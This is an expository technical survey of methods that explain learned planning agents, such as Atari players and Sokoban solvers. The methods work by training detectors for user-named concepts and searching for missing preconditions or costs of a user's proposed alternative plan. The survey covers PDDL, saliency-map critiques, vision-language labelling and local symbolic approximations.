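# Explaining learned and neural planning agents in the user's own symbolic concepts

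## What planning explanations need and learned agents lack

Post hoc symbolic explanation methods explain an artificial agent's choices in terms its user already understands. The agent may be a neural network that plays a video game, a robot controller, or a planner that searches through a simulator, and it contains no description of the task that the user could read. The methods build a small description of the task afterwards, from facts the user has named, and use it to answer questions such as why the agent did not take a different route. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic version and tests it on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

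The answers take their form from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Classical planners use a model of the task that a person can read. Learned agents usually have no such model, so the explainer has to build the part of one needed to answer the question.

### Readable planning models

A symbolic planning model describes each state as the set of facts that are true in it. Every action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can execute it), effects (facts it makes true or false) and often a cost. In the notation of *GenePlan* (2026), an action a has preconditions pre(a), add effects eff⁺(a) and delete effects eff⁻(a). The agent can execute a in state s if s contains every fact in pre(a). The next state is then (s \ eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a), which removes the deleted facts from s and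 then adds the new ones.

Researchers mostly write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Here is one action from Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot arm moves blocks around on a table. It follows the version in *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation* (2025), with a cost of 1 added:

```
(:action pickup
  :parameters   (?b - block)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
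  :effect       (and (holding ?b)
                     (not (arm-empty)) (not (ontable ?b)) (not (clear ?b))
                     (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The arm can pick up block b if the arm is empty, b is on the table and nothing is on top of it. Afterwards the arm holds b, and the three facts that made the action possible are no longer true. Expressions like (clear ?b) are predicates, which are facts with a slot for an object.

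Suppose that block B sits on block A, that A and a third block C stand on the table, and that the goal is for the arm to hold A. The planner takes B off A, puts B on the table and picks up A, at a total cost of 3. A user asks why the arm does not pick up A straight away. Planning researchers call such an alternative a foil. The reason this one fails is easy to find in the model. The pickup action requires (clear A), which is false while B is on A, so the answer is the missing precondition. Another user wants B to end up on C, and proposes taking B off A, putting it on the table, picking it up again, stacking it on C and then picking up A. This foil is executable and reaches the goal, so the answer is that it costs 5 instead of 3.

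Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) trace the need for explanation to a mismatch between the plan on offer and the plan the user expected. Other kinds of explanation in planning include causal links, which record that one action makes true a fact that a later action needs. For example, taking B off A makes (clear A) true. All of these explanations draw on facts, preconditions and effects that someone has already written down, and they help only a user who knows what "clear" and "ontable" mean.

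In *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati argue that PDDL also suits human users because it rests on concepts from folk psychology, the everyday way people make sense of one another's actions. If they are right, people will want answers in terms of preconditions and effects even from an agent that uses neither.

### Policies, values and simulators

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The state-value function V^π(s) estimates the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) estimates the same total if the agent first takes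 action a in s and then follows π. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute these functions.

The Atari players in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), for example, use a network that receives a greyscale picture of the game, 80 by 80 pixels. Four layers that respond to visual patterns and one layer that carries information over from earlier frames turn the picture into a score for each possible action and one number for the value of the situation. The network has no variable labelled "ball" or "paddle".

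Numbers like these rank the actions without giving grounds. If Q(s, jump) is higher than Q(s, left), the agent expects more reward from jumping, and a user who asks why gets no further than that. A bare policy offers even less, because it makes no prediction about the action that the agent did not take. To examine a foil at all, the explainer needs an internal model: whatever the agent or its simulator uses to predict the result and cost of an action. Sreedharan and colleagues use the term very broadly. It covers tables of states and transitions, neural networks that predict the next state in a code of their own, and ordinary simulators. They write it as

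M = ⟨S, A, T, C⟩

where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, or the failure state ⊥ if the action is invalid or breaks a hard constraint. C(s, a) is the cost.

This looks much like a planning model, but its states, S, are different. A planning state is a set of separate facts, and the explainer can cite one of them. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, a state was the content of the game's memory, an array of bytes. T may well return ⊥ for walking left from a particular array, but no item in the array is labelled "skull on the left".

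Sreedharan and his co-authors use the term "vocabulary mismatch" for cases where the agent represents the task in terms that the user does not have or does not understand. Translating the agent's internal model into symbols does not solve the problem. Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out that quite different PDDL models, built on different facts, can describe the same set of transitions. A program that invents its own symbols could therefore produce a perfectly accurate model that is useless as an explanation, such as one in which walking left requires "p17". They conclude that a person has to supply at least some of the vocabulary.

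Another option is to force the agent to decide in terms of the user's concepts. The concepts would then be real inputs to the decision, but they would also limit how well the agent could perform. Sreedharan and Kambhampati prefer to let the agent use whatever representation works and to introduce the user's concepts only for explanation. That seems sensible for performance, but it means different mechanisms produce the decision and the explanation.

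### The skull in Montezuma's Revenge

On the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge the player's character, Panama Joe, starts on the highest platform and has to get to a key. In the example of Sreedharan and colleagues, the agent's plan takes Joe down to the lowest level, over a skull with a jump, and on to the key, for a total cost of 20. The user proposes two foils. In one, Joe walks left where the agent made him jump. In the other he attacks the skull and then carries on to the key. (The original game has no attack action; the researchers added one for the sake of illustration.)

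Running the foils in the internal model shows that the walk ends in ⊥ and that the attack plan costs more than 20, but the system still has no way to explain why to the user. It should answer that "move left" fails here because its precondition "skull not on the left" is false, and that attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500.

A replay seems simpler than an explanation, but it may not show the user why an action is bad. If the system showed Joe walking left and dying, someone new to the game may not see whether the cause was the skull, the spot on the floor, or the lack of some item. A missing item is a reasonable guess, since Joe could pass the skull safely if he had a sword, which he cannot get on that screen. A replay would help even less with the attack, because the user would watch it succeed and might see no sign of its cost of 500.

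Another candidate is the saliency map, a heat map over the agent's input that is brightest where the pixels matter most to its output. Greydanus and colleagues make one by blurring. They blur a small patch of the current frame around position (i, j), run the network again, and measure how far the action scores have moved:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here I is the sequence of frames so far, I′ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame, and π_u is the action scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Repeating this calculation at points across the frame gives the map.

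Maps like this can be informative. One of their agents beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time, and it seemed to lure the opponent out of position before a winning shot. The saliency map showed that, as the agent lined up the shot, its scores depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise routine that worked against that one predictable opponent.

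*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how far such inferences can be trusted. It collected 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, from 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers also ran their own tests. Agents that play Breakout often make a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the saliency map highlights the tunnel, which suggests that the agent is aiming for it. When the researchers mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, the saliency pattern did not carry over. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Altering the display hurt the agent's play to varying degrees depending on the type of change, while the saliency stayed much the same.

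These results come from two games and one training method, so they do not show how often saliency maps mislead in general. But the reason Atrey and colleagues give for the problem applies more widely. Blurring changes pixels without changing any fact of the game, and the person looking at the map supplies the concept. A bright patch over the skull would fit an agent that treats the skull as a danger, a target or a landmark. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) identify another ambiguity in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. In agents that work by estimating values, the outputs combine how good the situation is with how good each action is, so a bright patch may concern either.

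Even an unambiguous map would show only which pixels influence the scores now, whereas the user wants to know what goes wrong if Joe walks left. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, make the same criticism of all techniques that score input features. They argue that these techniques may identify what influenced a single action, but don't explain how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

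### Preference accounts and process accounts

Pat Langley's *Varieties of Explainable Agency*, on the programme of the explainable-planning workshop at the automated planning conference ICAPS (2019), distinguishes preference accounts from process accounts. A preference account explains why one plan is better than another, however the agent found it. A process account explains how the agent actually came to its decision. "Walking left would have killed Joe" is a good answer if the user's question calls for a preference account. But it is true of the game whether the network had picked up on the skull, had memorised a sequence of joystick moves, or was lucky, and the user would need a process account to know which.

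Sreedharan and Kambhampati consider post hoc symbolic explanations particularly well suited to explaining why one plan is preferred to another, since one can evaluate both plans on the symbolic model without knowing how the agent reached its choice. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, holds more strictly that an explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, which rules out plausible rationalisations after the fact and opaque policies learned from large training sets.

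Much of this disagreement depends on what the explanation is for. A person working out a good plan with a system needs to know whether the foil is worse, and a preference account is enough to establish that. Someone deciding whether to run the agent on an unfamiliar screen needs to know what the agent responds to. For that person, a true statement about the skull could do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the agent.

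### Assumptions and steps of the basic method

Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the explainer can sample the internal model, that is, try an action in a state and observe the next state and the cost. They also assume that the task is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent's solution is a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state I to a goal state. They also assume that the agent reasons soundly with its internal model, so its behaviour agrees with what the model predicts.

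Determinism seems the easiest of these to give up. Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that in a game that involves chance, the system could run the foil many times and explain its worst, best or most likely outcome, without changing the rest of the procedure. Soundness is harder to give up, at least for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the agent as well as the task, and they concede that it is often hard to guarantee with current reinforcement learning.

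Under these assumptions a plan π can be preferable to a foil π_f in two ways. The foil may be invalid, because one of its actions leads to ⊥ or because it never reaches the goal. Or it may be valid but dearer, with C(I, π) < C(I, π_f). If the foil turns out to be as good as the plan or better, the system can simply switch to it. Otherwise the explanation comes about as follows:

1. The user supplies a vocabulary of concepts, yes-or-no facts about a state such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" or "skull on the left".
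2. The system trains a classifier for each concept from examples of states where it holds and states where it does not. It can now turn an array of bytes or a picture into a list of the user's facts.
3. The system runs the foil in the internal model to see whether it fails or costs too much, then samples other states near the plan and the foil and tries the relevant actions there.
4. From these samples it learns one component of a symbolic model: a precondition that was missing when the foil failed, or a minimum cost for an action whenever certain concepts hold.
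5. It gives the user that component as the answer. If none of the user's concepts can account for the failure or the cost, the vocabulary is incomplete, and the system has to ask for more.

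## Collecting the user's concepts and training detectors for them

The first two steps of the basic method turn a phrase such as "skull on the left" into a function that the explainer can run on the agent's states. The classifier cᵢ for each concept outputs 1 if the concept holds in state s and 0 if it does not. Running all the classifiers on one state gives the set

C(s) = {cᵢ : cᵢ(s) = 1}

which has the same form as a state in a planning model. The system learns preconditions and costs from these sets, so a poor classifier can spoil an explanation even when the user has named exactly the right fact.

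### Who supplies the concepts

The obvious source of concepts is the user. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting users watch the agent or play the game, then asking them which facts they think matter. Domain experts could also supply concepts this way. Sreedharan and colleagues think a shared database for each task would scale better, because it would be tiring for one person to supply every concept with its examples. Carrie Cai and colleagues built a database like this for medical concepts in 2019. For everyday scenes, existing programs that recognise objects and the relations between them could supply some of the vocabulary.

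A drawback of sharing is that a borrowed concept keeps its contributor's meaning. One person may use "next to the skull" to mean touching it, while another may mean within a jump of it. Sreedharan and Kambhampati note that the person who specifies the vocabulary need not be the one who asks the question, but they set the distinction aside.

In their scheme, a user teaches the system a simple fact by picking out states where it is true and states where it is false. For a relation, the user first labels the objects involved and then gives positive and negative examples. This assumes that the user can see the states, so an agent that works on game memory has to display them as pictures. Actions may need names too, because a robot's own actions are small changes in its joint angles, while a person watching thinks of the robot as picking up a cup. The user can label stretches of recorded behaviour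 or demonstrate the action, and the system trains a classifier that maps a whole trajectory to the name of an action.

### The detectors for Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

Sreedharan and his co-authors chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves, without involving users. They wrote ten concepts for each of two screens and made sure the lists covered the failures they wanted to explain. They collected states by random walks from points on the agent's plan, and wrote scripts that read the game's memory to find states where each concept held. Most concepts had about 600 positive examples ("skull on the left" had 546 and "skull on the right" 563) and twice as many negative ones.

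The classifiers used AdaBoost, which combines many very simple classifiers into a weighted vote. They took the memory bytes as input. The researchers trained them on 70% of the examples and tested them on the rest, where accuracy ranged from 98.57% to 100% and averaged 99.72%.

For Sokoban, the researchers did ask people for concepts. Graduate students who did not know the research played one of two variants in a web browser. In the first, a switch changed the cost of pushing the box, and in the second, pushing from certain pink cells cost more. The researchers explained concepts with three examples from Pac-Man, then asked the students which concepts mattered for particular actions. They merged descriptions that meant the same thing and removed answers that described strategies, along with a few they could not understand. This left 25 concepts from six students for the switch variant and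 38 from seven students for the pink cells.

They then wrote a script for each concept and ran 1,000 episodes to collect examples. Some concepts rarely came up, and the final vocabularies had 18 and 32 concepts. The classifiers were convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and took pictures of the game as input. Their average accuracy was 99.46% in the switch variant, with about 216 positive examples per concept, and 99.34% in the other, with about 178.

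These figures come from script-generated labels, so they do not show how well detectors would perform if trained on a user's few hand labels. A script reads the exact game state and applies the same rule hundreds of times without error, while a person would label far fewer states, make mistakes, and hesitate over borderline cases. Anyone who can write the script also already has a perfect detector and does not need to train one. The experiments do show that ordinary classifiers can learn concepts like these when clean labels are plentiful.

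Average accuracy can also overstate how well a detector works for a rare concept. In the Sokoban experiments, every sampled state without the concept served as a negative example, so a classifier that always predicted the concept was absent would have scored well on the rarest concepts. In Montezuma's Revenge, a third of the test examples were positive, but the concepts held in only 0.05% to 20.6% of the states that the system went on to sample. If the detector for the rarest concept wrongly fired on 0.28% of the states where the concept was absent, it would produce more than five false alarms for every state where the concept held.

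Some of the less accurate Montezuma detectors also failed to detect a concept in states where it held, and a search that treated their output as certain rejected the correct precondition. The researchers therefore used a version of the search that treats each detector's output as uncertain evidence and lowers the probability of the explanation accordingly.

### Relations, combinations and history

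The classifiers above each detect one fixed fact, but planning models use predicates with slots for objects. If the set of objects is finite, the system can compile a predicate into separate yes-or-no concepts, one for each way of filling the slots. On a board of 100 cells, at(player, cell) becomes 100 concepts. For n blocks, on(x, y) becomes n(n − 1) concepts, which is 20 for five blocks and 90 for ten, so adding a block would require new detectors.

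Negated concepts need no extra classifiers, since the system can flip the output of an existing one. Sreedharan and his co-authors doubled their lists this way, to 20 concepts for each Montezuma screen and to 36 and 64 for the Sokoban variants. This helped because the missing precondition was a negated concept in three of their four Montezuma examples ("not on the rope", "not on the left ledge" and "skull not on the left").

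Preconditions can also involve "or". In the version of the skull example that Sreedharan and Kambhampati give, Joe can move left if he is not next to the skull or if he has a sword. The search looks only for lists of facts that must all be true, so Sreedharan and colleagues treat the whole "or" as one new concept:

c_new = ¬next_to_skull ∨ has_sword

The system can calculate the value of a clause such as "A or B" from the detectors it already has for A and B, with no further labelling. Any logical formula can be rewritten as such clauses joined by "and" (its conjunctive normal form), so this covers every precondition that the vocabulary can express. But each concept can appear in a clause as it is, negated, or not at all, so n concepts give 3ⁿ − 1 possible clauses, and ten concepts give 59,048. A practical system would have to use only short clauses, and users would probably not want long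 ones. The published experiments added only negations.

Some concepts depend on what happened earlier. In the Sokoban variant with the switch, each visit to the switch cell turns the switch on or off and changes the cell's colour. Without the colour change, no classifier could tell from the current picture whether the switch was on. Sreedharan and his co-authors propose training the detector for such a concept on trajectories. The detector's output can then serve as an ordinary fact in the symbolic model, but the explainer has to keep the history of every state it samples.

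*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement, in which a robot chooses its next skill by running a decision tree over concepts. The system computes the concepts for each image separately and, where a task needs it, gives the tree the previous step's values along with the current ones. The previous step's values help a robot that needs to know what it was just doing, but they would not be enough for counting visits to a switch.

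### Training on states or on activations

A classifier's input can be the state itself, as in the experiments above, or the agent's activations, which are the values that the units in its network take in that state. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, among others, had taken the second approach by 2016, using simple classifiers called probes. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues used it to explain image classifiers in concepts that a user specifies, representing each concept by a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", they recorded a layer's activations for pictures with stripes and for other pictures, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups. The vector v is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped examples. If h is the network's score for a class such as "zebra", the product ∇h · v measures how much the score rises when the activations shift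 slightly in the striped direction.

A detector trained on states is enough for a preference account. It works with every agent that plays the same game and with a plain simulator, which has no activations. A detector trained on activations works for only one network and can fail just because that network doesn't encode the concept. However, it gives some evidence about what information the agent encodes.

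That evidence needs a control, because a classifier might work out the concept itself from its input. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of a Sokoban agent and comparison probes on the raw observation. If the probes on activations do better, the difference probably comes from the agent's own processing. The concepts were the agent's future moves onto each square and the directions in which it would push boxes. Activations are the natural place to look for facts like these about the agent's intentions. A successful probe does not show that the agent uses the information. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested that separately by editing the activations and checking whether the agent's action changed.

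### Choosing which states to label

Work on another kind of agent has brought down the number of labels. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, train agents whose policies have to decide through a layer of concepts. The usual way to train them requires the correct concepts for every state the agent meets, which came to between 1 million and 15 million labels in their five test environments. Their own method works in rounds:

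1. Run the current policy and keep each state only with some fixed probability. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would be a waste.
2. Train several concept classifiers independently on the labels collected so far, and measure how much they disagree about each unlabelled state.
3. Ask for labels on the states with the most disagreement, and repeat from step 2 until the round's budget has run out.
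4. Train the main concept network on all the labels, freeze it, and train the policy on top of it. The better policy reaches new states, and the next round starts from there.

For N classifiers g₁, …, g_N the disagreement score is

α(s) = 1 − max_c (1/N) Σᵢ [gᵢ(s) = c]

where the bracket is 1 if classifier i outputs the value c and 0 otherwise. If three out of five classifiers output "door open" and two "door closed", the score is 0.4. If they all agree, it is 0.

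This method needed 300 labels in each of two small grid worlds, 500 in a pole-balancing task, 3,000 in the Atari game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. The agents reached nearly the maximum reward in all five. The concept error was 5% in DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door, and close to zero in the other grid world. It was also 5% in Boxing, where a position counted as correct if it was within 5 pixels of the true one. The selection steps reduced the error in DoorKey, which was 20% without the random skipping of states and 16% without the disagreement score.

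One label here covers every concept in a state. DoorKey has 12 concepts, so 300 labels mean 3,600 separate values, which would still take a volunteer several hours. The "human" labels came from the games' source code or memory, so these results, like the Sokoban ones, show only how many labels the method needs if the labels are right.

An explainer could reuse steps 1 to 3 almost unchanged. It has less use for the repeated rounds, because the agent it explains has already finished learning. But it would also have to collect states around the user's foil, which the agent may never reach on its own.

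### Vision-language models as labellers and detectors

Since then, researchers have increasingly used vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, for the labelling. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get labels from them. The first scores how similar a numerical code for the image is to a code for the concept's name. The second uses an object detector that draws a box around the named thing. The third asks the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the concept is present in the image. Wen and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions because a high similarity score does not guarantee that the concept is present, which is a particular problem for facts like whether a door is open.

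They have a model such as GPT-5.1 judge every concept in every training image, and then train a small detector on its answers. A fixed vision network turns an image into a list of features h, and the value of concept k is

c⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(pₖ (Wh)⁽ᵏ⁾ + qₖ)

where W, pₖ and qₖ are learned and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The robot no longer needs the large model after that. No person labels concepts at any point, but no user chooses them either, because a language model writes the list. The training also rewards concept values that help to predict the right skill. That may improve the robot's decisions, but it could pull a detector away from what its name means to a person.

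Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels were wrong 13% of the time in the easier grid world and 30% of the time in DoorKey. Detectors trained on those labels had similar error rates of 13% and 31%. In Boxing and Pong, GPT-4o was wrong 82% and 87% of the time, but most of the concepts there were quantities with hundreds of possible values, so we can't infer much from these figures about yes-or-no facts. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

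Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, found just as wide a spread when they used a vision-language system to mark the pixels of a named object in the view from a robot's wrist camera. The overlap with the true region, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.91 in a lifting task, 0.23 for a microwave and 0.007 for a knob, which the system often missed or confused with something else. Their robot uses the marked regions only as hints during training, and it succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task even with artificially corrupted regions that were only 25% accurate. An agent's success is therefore no evidence that its concept labels are good. An explainer needs much more accurate labels, since it repeats the concepts to the user as facts.

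A vision-language model can also act as the detector itself. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) turns each predicate into a question, so that (holding bowl) becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and uses the answers to update a symbolic planner's state. Averaged over the models and variants tested, this solved 46% of tasks in a visual version of Blocksworld but only 5% in a simulated household, where the robot saw only part of its surroundings and errors built up. The more facts a state contains, the less likely a model is to get them all right. If it is right about each of 20 predicates 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole state right only 36% of the time.

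*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) has the setting closest to post hoc explanation, with a simulator and a list of predicates but no model of the actions. The system first prompts a vision-language model for the objects in the picture and their types. It then prompts for the predicates that hold, and restricts the output so that each slot can only contain an object of the right type that was already found. This avoids both the long list of compiled propositions and a separate question for each of them. In the tests, the vision-language model was given three worked examples and no further training.

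The table gives the F1 scores for predicates. F1 combines the share of predicted facts that are true with the share of true facts that the model predicts. A perfect score is 1.

| Test images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, real images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Blocksworld, 3D simulator | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.881 |
| Cooking, real images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
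| Tower of Hanoi, real images | 0.886 | 0.973 | 0.784 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 3D simulator | 0.950 | 0.763 | 0.841 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0.851 | 0.695 | 0.754 |

Objects were easier to detect than predicates, with most scores above 0.95. The kitchen was hard partly because its objects are small. Both the kitchen and the Tower of Hanoi also include facts that never change from state to state, which the models struggled to learn from a few examples.

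These results are the most encouraging so far for a user with little patience for labelling, because three examples are a realistic request. However, each example must describe a complete state correctly, and the method needs a picture or a description in words, so it cannot use raw game memory. The Montezuma search sampled up to 500 states for one question, so asking a large model a separate yes-or-no question about each of ten concepts in every state would take up to 5,000 calls. Having the large model label some states once and then training a small detector on those labels, as Wen and colleagues do, takes fewer calls.

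### Learning what "left of" means in each game

Even a common phrase can need a different detector in each task. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only when the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to judge a gate's position before reaching it.

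Their system learns one small network for each relation. Its input is the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, scaled to the size of the screen, so the same network works for any pair. A language model first writes a rough definition of the relation as a piece of Python code. Training then minimises

L = L_RL + (1 − γ·t/T) · c · L_align

where L_RL is the usual loss for an agent that learns from reward, and L_align measures how far the network departs from the rough definition over a grid of positions. The constant c sets the weight of the definition, t is the current training step out of T, and γ controls how much that weight fades. Without the definition, nothing would stop the agent from swapping "left" and "right".

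In a simplified Kangaroo without enemies, agents with the learned relations scored 3,540 or 3,625, depending on which language model wrote the rough definitions. Agents with relations written by human experts scored 3,683. Using the rough definitions without learning gave 1,112 and 910, and learning without the definitions gave 1,280. The system still needs to be given the list of predicates and the rules that use them, and it reads the positions of the objects from the game's memory.

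Training on reward changes what the relations mean, which is a problem for explanation. The agents improved as their relations moved further from the language model's definitions. Some of that was sensible adaptation to the game, but some of the learned relations were plainly wrong. "Left of the ladder" sometimes held for a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching it earned a large reward. If an explainer used that detector, it could report that the player's character in Kangaroo was on a ladder when the user could see that it was not.

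## Finding why the user's alternative fails or costs more

Running the foil shows that walking left kills Joe, but not why. To find the reason, the explainer tries the same action in other states and uses the detectors to compare the facts that hold there.

Sreedharan and colleagues use one search for foils that fail and another for foils that cost too much. Both searches assume that, near the plan and the foil, the task behaves like a small planning model written in the user's concepts.

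### The local symbolic approximation

The idea of a local model comes from work on classifiers, where Marco Ribeiro and colleagues popularised it in 2016. To explain one output of a complicated classifier, they fitted a simple model that only had to be accurate for similar inputs. Sreedharan and Kambhampati propose the same for plans, using a symbolic model that only has to be accurate for some states and actions.

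Let V be the user's vocabulary and Ŝ the set of states that the model has to cover. C(s) is still the set of concepts that hold in s. To avoid a clash of symbols, cost(s, a) will stand for the cost in the internal model. A symbolic model is a local symbolic approximation on Ŝ if it has a matching action a′ for every action a, and if the following hold for every state s in Ŝ:

1. a′(C(s)) = C(T(s, a)), where C(⊥) = ⊥
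2. cost′(C(s), a′) = cost(s, a)
3. The symbolic goal is the set of facts that all goal states in Ŝ share.

Condition 1 covers both preconditions and effects. If walking left from s kills Joe, the symbolic action must be impossible given the facts in C(s). If Joe survives, the symbolic action must produce exactly the facts that hold in the next state. So when two states have the same facts, each action must either fail in both or produce the same facts in both. If Joe can walk left in one of them but dies in the other, no model in that vocabulary is a local approximation.

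A state can meet the symbolic goal in condition 3 without being a goal state. Suppose Joe can finish at either of two doors, with the key in hand. If the only fact the two goal states share is "holding the key", Joe would meet the symbolic goal anywhere on the screen as soon as he had the key. Sreedharan and colleagues end every plan with an artificial goal action that fails in any state that is not a goal. They do this so that one search can handle both kinds of invalid foil, since a foil that never reaches the goal now fails at its last action. The added action also solves the problem with the two doors.

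One of the three propositions they prove about these models is that a local symbolic approximation always exists if Ŝ and the set of actions are finite. The proof uses a separate concept for every state, such as "is state 212", and records the result and cost of each action in each state. The precondition for walking left is then "not state 212 and not state 305", and so on for every state where walking left fails. (The appendix describes this precondition as a disjunction, but it has to be a conjunction, because "not state 212 or not state 305" is true in every state.) Such a model is a lookup table, so its existence does not show that the user's own ten or twenty concepts are enough, and an answer that mentions state 212 would be useless to the user.

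Another proposition is that an approximation preserves preferences. If the approximation covers every state that the plan and the foil pass through, and the plan is preferable in the internal model, then the plan is also preferable in the symbolic model. This follows from the definition, since failures and costs agree. But more than one symbolic model can fit the same states. Suppose walking left works on the upper platforms and fails on the lowest one in the states on these two paths. A model in which walking left requires being high up would fit those states as well as a model that mentions the skull. To distinguish between them, the explainer has to look at states outside the two paths.

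The remaining proposition underlies the compound "or" concepts of the previous section, and Sreedharan and colleagues extend it to costs. It helps only if the user's concepts can express the precondition.

### Searching for a missing precondition

To explain a failure, the system only has to find one precondition of the failing action that was false at the time. It does not need the action's effects, its other preconditions or anything about other actions, so it avoids the extra work of learning a complete model. It runs the foil up to the first action that fails, a_fail, in state s_fail, and ignores the rest. If the user repairs that step, a later one may also fail, and the user would have to ask again.

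A lazier system could just list all the facts that are absent from s_fail and say that one of them is to blame. If the vocabulary is complete, that would be true. It would also be unhelpful, because a user who knows the concepts can see for themselves what is absent. Each Montezuma screen had ten concepts and their ten negations, so exactly ten of the twenty facts are absent in any state. The search narrows these down:

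```
1  candidates = V minus C(s_fail)
2  repeat up to L times:
3      s = a state from the sampler
4      if T(s, a_fail) is not ⊥:
5          keep only the candidates that are in C(s)
6          if one candidate is left, return it
7  return any remaining candidate
```

Line 1 starts with every fact that was absent when the foil failed. L in line 2 is the sampling budget, the maximum number of states the explainer may draw to answer one question. For Montezuma's Revenge, the sampler in line 3 used random walks from the plan, the same ones that had supplied the detectors' training examples.

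Line 4 tries the failing action in the sampled state. If it fails there too, the search moves on, because the failure only means that some precondition was missing, not which one. If the action works, line 5 deletes every candidate that is absent from that state, since the action worked without it. Jaime Carbonell and Yolanda Gil, among others, used this kind of elimination to learn action models in 1990.

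The shortcut in line 6 is safe only if the vocabulary is known to be complete. In that case, at least one real precondition was missing in s_fail, so if only one candidate is left, it must be that precondition. If the vocabulary might be incomplete, the search has to use its whole budget, because the last candidate might still be deleted. An empty list means the user's concepts are not enough.

In an invented example, Joe is on the lowest floor with the skull to his left, and the foil has him walk left. Three of the user's facts are absent: "on the highest platform", "holding the key" and "skull not on the left". The sampler then draws three states.

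| Sampled state | Does walking left work? | Candidates afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the highest platform, no key | Yes | On the highest platform; skull not on the left |
| Halfway up a ladder | No | No change |
| On the lowest floor, past the skull, no key | Yes | Skull not on the left |

The ladder counts as a failure because the researchers defined ⊥ for this game to include any action that killed Joe and any action, other than deliberately doing nothing, that left him where he was.

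If the detectors are perfect, the search never deletes a true precondition. Suppose c is a precondition of action a. Whenever a works in a sampled state s, c must be in C(s), so line 5 keeps it. Every precondition that was missing in s_fail is therefore still on the list at the end, even if the search has sampled only a few states.

A fact unrelated to the action can also stay on the list if it happens to be true in every sampled state where the action works. Without the third sample in the table, "on the highest platform" would still be on the list, and line 7 could return it. The user would then wrongly conclude that Joe can walk left only on the highest platform.

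The more common an irrelevant fact is, the longer it survives. If it holds in a share p of the states where the action works, and the samples are independent, it survives n successful samples with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9, this is 12% after 20 samples and 0.5% after 50. States from the same random walk resemble one another, so in practice the search needs more samples than this formula implies.

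Negated concepts can be much harder to rule out. The rarest concept in the Montezuma experiments held in 0.05% of the sampled states, so its negation held in 99.95%. Suppose that concept happened to be true when the foil failed, but had nothing to do with the failure. Its negation would still be on the list of candidates. If the concept is as rare where the action works as elsewhere, its negation would have a 78% chance of remaining on the list even after 500 successful samples. So the search may easily pick the wrong fact as the cause if the foil failed in a state that was unusual in more than one way.

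States where the action fails could sometimes help identify a precondition. Suppose two candidates, A and B, are left, and the action fails in a state where B holds, A is absent, and the search has already ruled out all the other absent facts. If the vocabulary is complete, A must be a precondition. The published search does not use such cases.

### How the choice of region changes the answer

The precondition the search finds also depends on which states it may sample. Sreedharan and Kambhampati note that their precondition for moving left, "not next to the skull or has a sword", reduces to "not next to the skull" on the first screen, where Joe can't get a sword.

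The search arrives at the same result. If it samples the whole game, it may find a state where Joe has a sword and walks left into a skull unharmed. It then correctly deletes "skull not on the left", because walking left does not strictly require it. The clause "skull not on the left or has a sword" would remain only if the vocabulary included it. If the search samples only the first screen, it finds no such state and keeps "skull not on the left".

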